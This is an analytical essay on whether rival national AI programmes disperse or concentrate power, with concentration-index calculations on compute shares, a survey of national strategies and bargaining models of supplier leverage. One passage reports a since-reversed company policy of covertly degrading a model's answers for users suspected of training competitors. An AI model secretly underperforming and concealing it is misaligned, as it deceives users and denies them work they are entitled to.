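# Competing national AI programmes: do rival systems disperse power or concentrate it?

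## The claim that rival AI powers prevent monopoly, and how to measure concentration

A national AI programme is a government's organised effort to build or secure AI models, the computing power they need and the people who know how to make them. Some governments run the work themselves, and others act through favoured companies. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else, and many smaller countries have started their own programmes, partly because they do not want to depend on either. Supporters of these programmes often argue that if several rival powers can build advanced AI, no single government or company will be able to control it.

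The argument is mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training and running them takes compute, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell access, which they can withdraw. Others release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Much of the worry about monopoly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), future AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do.

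An AI power is a state able to build models near the best in existence and to keep doing so even if others cut it off. Most national programmes do not come close to meeting this definition. A middle power is a state other than the United States and China with enough wealth, industry or talent to affect how AI develops. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal puts the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea in this group.

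### The case for more than one

If one government or company controlled all advanced AI, it could set the price and conditions of access once other countries' industries and armies depended on it, because any country that refused would have to do without. It could build its values into the systems everyone else used and keep them there while its lead lasted. It could also use those systems against its own citizens, with nobody outside strong enough to object. The controller might behave well, but only because it chose to restrain itself.

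A capable rival reduces that freedom. Customers facing bad terms can buy elsewhere, a state under threat can look for a protector, and values that one developer leaves out can survive in another's models. Rivalry protects citizens least reliably, because a foreign competitor gives a government no direct reason to treat its own people better.

Even the stronger parts of the claim depend on four conditions. The rival's models have to be good enough to substitute for the leader's, and the rival has to survive an attempt to cut it off and let others use what it builds. It also has to want to oppose the leader, since two suppliers that agree on a price are no better for the customer than one.

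People who favour plural development usually argue from history that societies with many centres of power have lasted and looked after their members, while some of the worst catastrophes of the twentieth century happened because one ruler or party had too much power. They think anyone who claims AI is an exception has to prove it, and that thought experiments about runaway machines are not enough. Nuclear weapons are a difficult case for this argument, because few people think the world would be safer with forty nuclear states than with nine.

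Another argument for having several developers is that at least one is more likely to produce an aligned AI system, meaning one that reliably does what people intend. If each developer independently had an 80% chance of doing so, three developers would have a chance above 99% of producing at least one aligned system. People could then side with that system in a conflict, or use systems of unrelated design to check each other, with less fear of collusion. But three developers would also have a 49% chance of producing at least one misaligned system, compared with 20% for a single developer, so the benefit depends on whether an aligned system can contain a misaligned one. The chances are not really independent either, because developers copy each other's methods.

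Some people who fear an AI monopoly propose open research instead of rival national programmes. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects that a handful of private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. He cites a policy of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, that could degrade a model's answers without telling the user when that user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski's complaint is that the company thought it was entitled to make the decision. He proposes an open research commons, paid for by governments, philanthropists and companies, and concedes that it would not match the budgets of the largest laboratories. A national programme that favoured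 one firm and kept its models secret would not help the researchers he has in mind.

The British think tank Chatham House expects that rising defence budgets and distrust between governments may produce a multipolar, fragmented AI industry that one or two actors would find harder to dominate. It divides the AI race into races to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy and to find uses for it, and thinks smaller countries have better prospects in the last two. Chatham House calls this market forecast speculative. A country can use AI well and still have no recourse if the owner of the best model withholds it. Segal is more doubtful about the middle powers, which he thinks may never catch up if frontier models keep needing colossal amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI starts to speed up its own development.

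Critics of the claim have three main replies. The first is that rivalry pushes each side to build faster and spend less time on safety. The second is that a government that sees itself in a race has a reason to gather power over its own companies and citizens. The third is that the competing programmes buy from the same few suppliers and leave most of the gains with whoever owns the technology.

Anthropic makes a different objection, about who the rival would be. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that the United States and its allies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up, because authoritarian governments would use the best models for automated repression. On this view, whether a second power is welcome or alarming depends on which state it is.

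### Three places where power can gather

Power is concentrated when a few actors hold most of the ability to decide what others can do. In AI, this can happen between states, if one or two countries hold nearly all the capacity, or within a state, if one agency, leader or company controls that country's capacity. It can also happen between suppliers and users, if everyone depends on a few firms for chips, cloud services or models.

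The balance of power between government and companies is already quite different in the United States and China. Segal reports that the US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. He regards the companies as independent geopolitical actors that could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over tax or regulation. In China, he writes, the Communist Party is plainly in command, even where companies' interests differ from its own.

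Economists who study competition have a standard way to put a number on concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the actors:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each actor's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large shares extra weight, so an actor with 50% adds 2,500 while one with 5% adds 25. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, American competition authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

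The index is easier to interpret when converted to an effective number of actors, which is 10,000 divided by the index. If n actors have equal shares, each holds 100/n per cent, so the index is 10,000/n and the effective number is n. If the shares are unequal, the effective number is how many equal actors would produce the same index.

Concentration can fall between states while rising inside one of them. Suppose state A has 80% of the world's compute and state B has 20%, with B's share split evenly among four laboratories. The index between the states is 6,800, or about 1.5 effective actors. To catch up, B's government merges the four laboratories into one national company and funds it until B has 40% of the world's compute and A has 60%. The index between the states falls to 5,200, and the effective number of actors rises to 1.9. Inside B, the effective number drops from four to one. If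 both states buy all their chips from the same firm, the index for chip supply stays at 10,000 throughout. Someone who measured only the concentration between states would conclude that power had dispersed.

Ownership of AI compute became more concentrated among suppliers even while governments were buying it. "Sovereign AI" is the chip designer Nvidia's label for compute projects that governments outside the United States support in their own national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Yet Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

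### Working the index with real shares

For May 2025, Segal gives the United States about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. GPUs are the chips that do most AI work, and a cluster is a large group of them working together. The figures come from Epoch AI's database, which assigns each cluster to the country where it is located. If the other countries' 10% is treated as a single block, the index is 75² + 15² + 10² = 5,625 + 225 + 100 = 5,950, or about 1.7 effective actors. Splitting that 10% into ever smaller pieces would lower the index only to 5,850, still about 1.7 effective actors.

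The newest shares come from a different method, which uses customs records to estimate where advanced AI chips end up. This is possible because nearly all of them go through Taiwan for packaging. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. If the other 18% is counted as one actor, the index is 5,184 + 100 + 324 = 5,608, or 1.8 effective actors. If it is divided among many very small actors, the result is 1.9 effective actors.

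The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, also reports from the same research that the United States took 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026. Its share alone contributes 6,084 to the index, so the number of effective actors for that half-year was between 1.5 and 1.6, however the other countries divided the rest.

| What the shares cover | United States | China | Others | Index | Effective actors |
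|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cluster performance, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5,850–5,950 | 1.7 |
| Compute acquired since 2022 (October 2026 estimate) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | 5,284–5,608 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Compute added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | 22% together with others | – | 6,084–6,568 | 1.5–1.6 |

The first row counts known clusters and the second tracks chip shipments, so the small difference between them may come entirely from the method and should not be read as a slow dispersal. The last two rows are comparable, and they show that newer additions are more concentrated than the accumulated total.

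The estimates for China are also uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using the cluster data, warns that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little. But even if China had twice the recorded cluster performance, the effective number of actors for May 2025 would rise only to 2.0. Counting notable AI models is a cruder measure, but it gives a similar result. Segal counts forty from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe, which gives 1.8 effective actors among those three.

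Counting companies instead of countries changes measured concentration far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI compute at about a quarter at the end of 2025. If the other four large American owners split their combined 46% evenly and every other owner were tiny, there would be nearly nine effective owners, and any less even split would give fewer. So the same chips have fewer than two effective owners when counted by state, but perhaps seven or eight when counted by company. Which count matters depends on whether the US government can make those companies act together.

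### What a share of compute leaves out

A chip's location does not show who controls it. In their *AI supply chain country report* (2026), Liu and Turobov distinguish where firms have their headquarters from where the work happens. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither headquarters nor operations in a country are enough to establish government control. Epoch AI notes that even the "sovereign" projects in Nvidia's sales seem to belong mostly to companies.

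Ownership figures also don't show who uses the chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but that omits smuggled chips and foreign capacity that Chinese firms rent. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling may have brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, about a third of all the compute in China, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese firms also rent compute abroad, which American export controls generally allow, according to Epoch AI.

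A country can also gain influence through a rival's hardware. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Those data centres count towards the American side of the index even when they run Chinese models.

The unit of measurement also matters. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's chips by number but only about 10% by performance, because it relies more on weaker chips. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably does not go to the top laboratories, so a country with a modest share overall could still put enough into one project to build a strong model.

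Shares also don't show growth in total compute. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, reports that the world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that kept a 10% share would, after two years, have more compute than the whole world had at the start. If a rival needs a fixed amount of compute to deter an attack or offer a usable substitute, it can therefore reach that amount without gaining share. But growth doesn't help if the rival has to keep pace with the leader, because the leader's compute has grown just as fast.

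Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that a sevenfold American advantage in compute currently goes with a lead in models of six to nine months, so the index doesn't reliably show how far behind the follower is. The index can also overstate countries' independence. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Counting the actors able to cut off supply would therefore give a quite different result from counting the countries where the chips are located.

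## What published national AI strategies aim for

Supporters of rival AI programmes assume that a second or third power would want to oppose the leader and would let other countries use its technology. National strategies are the best public evidence of whether governments want to do either, though governments write them partly to impress investors, voters and each other. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with funding for their own compute.

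### The United States wants to win and to supply everyone else

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by presenting AI as a race in which America is competing for "global dominance". It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A quotation from President Trump at the front calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, which leaves little room for a second power as a healthy check.

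The White House sees China as its main rival. It wants to keep advanced chips away from adversaries, explore ways to verify where exported chips are, and test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also notes that America and its close allies hold near-monopolies on many of the components and processes used to make chips. It treats these as an asset to protect, and proposes new export controls on the sub-systems inside chipmaking machines.

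America's AI Action Plan makes some arguments against concentration, but they concern companies. It favours open-weight models partly because start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and it quotes Vice President Vance's warning that onerous regulation would unfairly benefit incumbents. It objects to one country depending on another when the supplier is an adversary.

The White House wants to export the full American "stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join what it calls America's AI alliance. It argues that countries America fails to supply would turn to its rivals. This is some evidence for the pluralist claim, since the government cites competition as a reason to sell. In return, the White House wants allies to adopt American export controls and not "backfill", meaning sell what American firms may not. If they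 do backfill, it suggests using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

The export programme for American AI puts this offer into practice. Groups of companies propose packages covering everything from hardware to applications, and the Commerce Department chooses among them. The news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) that the department had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as it expected. David Fogel, a Commerce official, called it "a race America has to win". Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department named the first 33 consortia in November. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) American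 diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the packages, and the chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, open to applications since 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering a full package.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and stop using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If they are right, the number of consortia will be a poor measure of how much influence Washington gains. Some of the sales are large, though. The agreement in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allows the export of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, a small state.

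American officials present these purchases as a form of independence. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. He urged governments to adopt AI quickly and not to aim for full self-sufficiency. In *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the White House also promised to include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages, send technical volunteers through the Peace Corps and start a fund at the World Bank. Kratsios's definition does not address what happens if the supplier changes its mind, since a country that owns excellent American technology could still need Washington's permission to replace or expand it.

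The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that the Commerce Department issued in November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore with advanced chips more easily than a Singaporean company can, even though the American government promises its customers sovereignty. The rule also restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, a practice that American controls had generally allowed.

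In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed to set up internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of these four measures gives foreign governments or customers any say. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police, and says the president increasingly treats American AI dominance as central to his legacy.

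### China offers to share abroad and seeks self-reliance at home

The Chinese State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about use, and sets targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. In October 2025, Communist Party leaders published recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, calling for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips, basic software and other technologies that China still buys abroad.

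In its documents for foreign readers, which emphasise sharing AI, China has come as close as any government to stating the anti-monopoly argument as policy. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". At the Shanghai conference where China released the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*. Reuters reported at the time that Li warned of AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

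Representatives of 29 countries signed the organisation's founding agreement in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among them. The organisation is based in Shanghai and is outside the United Nations system, although António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report from Chinese state media, quotes Guterres saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". President Xi Jinping called the new body China's answer to the Global South.

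So far the specific promises are modest. Xi pledged 5,000 training places over five years, or a thousand a year for all developing countries. The Chinese government also issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas, including access to computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). China gives models away but is also anxious to make its own chips, so it seems to want to be both the alternative to American AI and a leader in its own right.

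China and the United States are courting some of the same countries. Indonesia and Brazil helped to found the Shanghai organisation in July, and by November both were on the US list of places that need a chip licence. In the rule, the United States cites diversion as its reason and does not mention the organisation. Even so, the licence requirement gives both countries a practical reason to keep a Chinese option open.

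### Europe and Britain want more control, and accept foreign suppliers

The European Union's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 also sets out steps for the bloc to become a global leader in AI. Chatham House finds that the plan stresses democratic values, cultural diversity and trustworthy technology. A related digital diplomacy strategy calls for sovereign infrastructure to make Europe more independent. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that "there is no such thing as happy vassalage", expressing the fear of dependence behind these aims.

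The European Commission wants Europe to own more data centres and use more European models. It plans up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Europe has no company that makes comparable chips, so it would have to import most of them. Five gigafactories would hold about half a million chips, fewer than smugglers may have brought into China on Epoch AI's median estimate, although the gigafactories' newer chips would each do more computing. Apply AI, a follow-up strategy from October 2025, put about €1 billion towards AI adoption in industry and public services.

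Europe's worry about suppliers is mainly legal. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data, even data they store abroad. Chatham House reports that this troubles allies as well as adversaries. In November 2025 the European Commission opened market investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud practices limit competition. These investigations respond to concentration more directly than building a data centre does, because they could change the terms on which everyone in Europe buys cloud services.

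Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, aims for the country to make AI as well as buy it. The plan sorts compute into tiers:

- compute that the public sector owns or allocates
- privately owned compute located in Britain
- compute abroad, which Britain reaches through foreign partners

Britain's approach is unusually frank about dependence, since others will own most of the capacity in the last two tiers. Chatham House thinks fully homegrown AI might be preferable for national security but is not economically or practically realistic for Britain. Ministers have also set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) compares the unit to a venture capital firm and cites its investment in Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company. That investment also suggests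 dependence, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, founded Isomorphic.

Britain's newest proposal, the "Manchester Compact", would set rules on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek the compact. It might give countries without frontier models some say over those who have them, though it would not give any country more compute. The compact conflicts with the American position. Kratsios told the Indian summit that the United States firmly rejects attempts at global governance of AI.

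### Several states want a rank, but a rank is not a counterweight

South Korea is the clearest case of a state seeking third place. President Lee Jae-myung's government officially aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Chatham House reports that the government's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, with no critical part of the system depending on a foreign company or government, and freedom from what he calls the "neo-imperialism" of the American and Chinese race. For now, though, South Korea is buying chips from an American company. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 of them to the government and the country's largest companies.

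India's official programme, the IndiaAI Mission, aims to develop AI in India and make it work for the country. Its priorities include health care, agriculture and India's many languages. Prime Minister Narendra Modi expressed a larger ambition in a February 2026 interview with the news agency ANI, saying that India should be among the top three AI powers. The Mission's budget does not look like an attempt to reach that goal.

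Saudi Arabia's 2020 strategy aims for a place among the top 15 countries in AI by 2030. The country already ranked 14th on the 2024 Global AI Index, which Chatham House reproduces. Vietnam wants to be among the top four countries in south-east Asia for AI research and applications by 2030. The United Arab Emirates aims to be one of the leading nations by 2031, and Japan wants to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, though neither goal is a rank that anyone could check.

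Singapore ranked third on the same index in 2024, followed by Britain, France and South Korea. Singapore uses AI well in its public services, but nobody expects it to restrain the United States. The index scores 83 countries on implementation, innovation and investment, so a small, well-run state can rank high without being able to build a frontier model. A government could therefore reach its official target and still be nowhere near an AI power in the sense relevant to the argument about monopoly.

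Canada's aims are more modest. Its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy pays for public supercomputers and helps companies buy computing time, and Ottawa has not set a target rank for the country. In a November 2025 white paper, the Canadian government warned that the country's data sovereignty is at risk if another jurisdiction claims legal control over data stored there. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies). Canada would still face both dangers if the United States or China prevailed over the other.

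The Gulf states want to host data centres and invest in AI. Chatham House thinks the Emirates have sided with the United States. Abu Dhabi will host a one-gigawatt data centre cluster under OpenAI's Stargate project, and Emirati companies have partnerships with American ones. Saudi Arabia is less committed to either the United States or China. Its state-owned company HUMAIN invests in Arabic models meant to be independent of American and Chinese products, while Huawei supports the government's use of the cloud and American firms sign large deals with the kingdom. Of all these governments, Saudi Arabia's comes closest to routinely playing the two leading powers against each other. It is also authoritarian, so better terms for the government need not mean more freedom for its people.

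### Comparing the aims with the money

Announced sums are hard to compare because some are budgets, others are hopes for private investment, and they cover different periods. In the table, the figures for Stargate, the British private pledges, the South Korean headline sum and the two Gulf states come from Chatham House. The rest come from government announcements.

| | Stated goal | Money announced | Who pays |
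|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Global dominance | $500 billion for Stargate (2025) | Private companies |
| China | World's main AI innovation centre by 2030 | 344 billion yuan chip fund (2024); 60 billion yuan AI fund (2025) | Mostly the state and state-owned banks |
| European Union | Global leadership | €200 billion target, including €20 billion for gigafactories (2025) | About three-quarters private |
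| Britain | To make AI as well as buy it | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit; over £14 billion of inward investment (2025) | Mostly private |
| South Korea | Top three | $75 billion (2025) | Public and private |
| India | AI made in India and useful to it | ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, over five years (2024) | Mostly public |
| Japan | Easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Over ¥10 trillion for AI and chips by fiscal 2030 (2024) | Public support, including guarantees |
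| Canada | Secure access to compute | C$2 billion (2024), plus C$926 million (2025) | Public |
| United Arab Emirates | A leading nation by 2031 | $200 billion for infrastructure | Public wealth and partners |
| Saudi Arabia | Top 15 by 2030 | $20 billion investment target | Public and private |

The American government aims for dominance in AI but provides very little of the money. Its $3.3 billion for non-defence AI research equals about 3% of private investment in American AI. South Korea's government proposed about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, or roughly $7 billion. On public money alone, South Korea looks more ambitious, though the two figures cover different categories, since the Korean one includes buying chips and spreading AI through the economy.

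Private money reverses that picture. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who wrote in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. India's Mission averages about $250 million a year, less than a four-hundredth of American private investment in 2024. Because Indian companies also invest, this comparison overstates the gap between the countries, though not the gap between the Mission and the top three.

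The headline sums also exceed what governments have budgeted. South Korea's proposed spending for 2026 is about a tenth of its $75 billion headline figure. The European Union is counting on private companies for about €150 billion of its €200 billion. If those companies decide to put their data centres somewhere cheaper to run them, such as Texas, the strategy will fall short even if every government keeps its promises.

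Chatham House concludes that no middle power can feasibly compete with American and Chinese spending. It adds that even those two countries cannot become fully self-sufficient, because the supply chains are too interconnected. Spending is a poor measure of skill, and a cheaper way of building models would help every country that spends less. On present budgets, though, only China has a programme that could plausibly make it an AI power alongside the United States.

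### Which programmes are meant as a check on monopoly

The American plan aims to win. China's domestic plans also aim to lead, but Beijing presents its programme abroad as a remedy for monopoly. It may well be sincere, since a country that expects to come second has good reason to dislike monopoly. China would lose that reason if it came first, and neither its diplomatic documents nor the American plan contains a commitment to keep sharing from that position.

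Macron, Carney and the South Korean strategist all complain about dominance, but they want to keep their own countries from being dominated. A state can do that by securing its own supply while leaving its neighbours as exposed as before. The exceptions are public projects that release their work freely. Switzerland's Apertus is a fully open model that the public can inspect, and researchers in the European Union and Singapore are building multilingual models for whole regions. These projects come closest to the open research commons that Andy Konwinski wants. None is a frontier model, and their developers mostly talk about language, culture and transparency.

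Most of the other programmes are meant as a precaution. The World Economic Forum similarly calls sovereign AI "defensive by necessity" for most economies. It argues that only countries with surplus technology or capital can use AI to extend their influence abroad.

It is reasonable for Britain to want protection against being cut off by a foreign supplier, but only its public supercomputers, the smallest part of the system, are properly protected. They would keep running, along with any open-weight models already installed on them. Access to compute abroad could end the same day. Private data centres in Britain would keep their machines, but an American owner would have to obey American law.

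If the world's AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a country that could buy no new chips would have about an eleventh of its original share after two years. A country that started with 2% would have less than 0.2%. It could still keep hospitals and ministries running on older models, which may be worth the cost of the programme, but it could do little to restrain whoever had cut off its chip supply.

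Carney argued at Davos that countries can share the cost, because investing in resilience together is cheaper than each building a fortress. Liu also argues for small coalitions in which each member supplies something the others need, and thinks that trying to build everything at home can backfire. In one of Liu's examples, Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea then developed its own suppliers. The example supports building at home at least as well, because the two democracies already had a mutually useful trading relationship, and South Korea reduced Japan's hold over it by being able to make the chemicals itself. A coalition would have to ensure that a member lost out by cutting off another, but the published strategies contain many partnerships and very few penalties for breaking one.

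## How a second supplier limits what the leader can withhold

A country that will never build a frontier model can still resist pressure from its supplier if it can get a model elsewhere. Economists call the best deal a buyer could get elsewhere its outside option. A seller can't demand more than the buyer would lose by taking that option, because beyond that point the buyer would be better off switching.

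Suppose a year's use of the best model is worth 100 to a country after it has paid the normal price, and a year's use of the next best is worth 80. The owner of the best model can demand concessions worth up to 20, perhaps a tax exemption for its companies or the use of a military base. If the country had no alternative, the owner could demand up to 100. The second supplier limits these demands even if it sells nothing, as long as the country could credibly switch to it.

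The 20 is the most the leader can get. It also loses a customer if talks fail, so it may settle for less, especially if the customer sells it something it needs.

### Two suppliers are not always alternatives

*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal model. In the model, two dominant powers, the United States and China, sell technology to the rest of the world and threaten to cut off any country that refuses their demands. They can ask for money or political concessions, or tell the country to buy less from the other power. "Boundary" countries use technology from both powers, while "allies" can use only one power's.

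A boundary country's protection depends on how similar the two technologies are. Let s be 0 if they do completely separate jobs and 1 if they are perfect substitutes. If the two are equally good, prices stay fixed and the powers demand only payments, the model's production function simplifies to:

value with both suppliers = 100 / (1 + s)

value with one supplier = 50

Each power can demand the difference between these two values.

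| Similarity (s) | Value with both | Value with one | Each power can demand | The country keeps, if both demand the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 50 | 17 | 33 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

In the top row, the country has two suppliers but no protection, because neither can replace the other. A government that relied on American models and Chinese robots would be in roughly this position. In the bottom row, the second technology adds nothing useful, but the country keeps everything because if either supplier withholds its technology, the country can use the other's.

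The leader's closest allies may get the least help from a second AI power. Allies can't use the rival's technology, so they have no alternative if the leader cuts them off. This restriction is weaker in AI, because anyone in Canada or Britain can download a Chinese model, but a defence ministry in either country would struggle to rely on one.

Uncommitted countries have more to gain. Fortune's *Everyone is hedging* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes "swing countries" that gain power as the United States and China divide the world into AI blocs. Kazakhstan attracts investment from both, though the report calls its position "very precarious".

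### How the protection fails

A second supplier does little to limit the leader if its model is much worse. If the leader's model is worth 100 to a country and the alternative is worth only 30, the leader can demand 70. The gap can also matter more than a comparison of the two models suggests. Anton Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that firms with inferior AI risk losing to rivals with better systems, and points to high-frequency trading, where firms spend enormous sums to gain microseconds. A model that would be worth 80 to a country on its own might be worth 50 once the country's competitors have the best one.

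The rival may also attach conditions. If it offers the model worth 80 but wants political support that would leave the country 25 worse off, the outside option falls to 55 and the leader can demand 45. Switching costs have the same effect. If rewriting software and retraining staff for the new model costs 15, the outside option is worth 65 in the first year without political conditions. With both the conditions and the switching costs, it is worth 40 and the leader can demand 60, even though the rival's model itself is worth 80.

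Finally, the two suppliers might restrict access together, which would reduce the outside option to zero and raise the leader's ceiling back to 100. They could do this for safety rather than profit. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep models with dangerous cyber skills away from everyone else, the agreement might make the world safer and still leave third countries with nothing to bargain with.

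Even without an agreement, the leader has reasons to weaken the alternative. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) stresses that powerful states can manipulate the alternatives available to a buyer. In Clayton and colleagues' model, the leader has the strongest incentive to do this when the two powers' products are close substitutes. It then accepts lower profits from selling inputs such as chips to its rival, because a weaker rival gives it more power over everyone else. It also presses third countries to stop buying from the rival. A second AI power should therefore expect the leader to try to weaken it if its products become good substitutes.

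This doesn't necessarily cancel the benefit. If each power tries to pull a boundary country away from the other, their demands partly offset each other, and each may improve its own product to gain influence. The country can be worse off when the powers accommodate each other, because their demands then add up.

Even a little diversification may greatly reduce a dominant supplier's power. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* estimates that a supplier's power rises disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply of an input. By that logic, moving a tenth of its work to a second supplier protects a government more if it depends entirely on one supplier than if it already splits its purchases evenly. The paper also warns that when every country diversifies without coordinating, the world economy fragments more than it needs to.

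### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a leader can withhold will change as the technology does. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, builds a framework on two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the frontier premium (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026). The premium is the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. In the example above the premium is 20, so the leader can demand at most 20.

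The two variables combine to give four scenarios. The strategy for Chokepoint World in the table is Carnegie's. In the other three rows, the remaining names are matched to the combinations they fit, and the strategies come from applying the outside-option argument to each.

| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What the leader can withhold | Strategy for a middle power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
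| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Most of the value, and more each year | Hold a place in the AI supply chain, or some other tie, that makes a cut-off costly for the United States |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | A lot, but the terms change slowly | Negotiate a guaranteed level of access and use the time to develop alternatives |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Little | Reorganise companies and public services quickly, since competitors can get similar models |
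| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Little | Buy whatever is cheap and spend the money on using it well |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group has advanced systems that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and American developers learn to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. These conditions give it the means and the motive to restrict its best models, and Winter-Levy and co-authors expect it to do so more aggressively as the models' military and cyber abilities grow.

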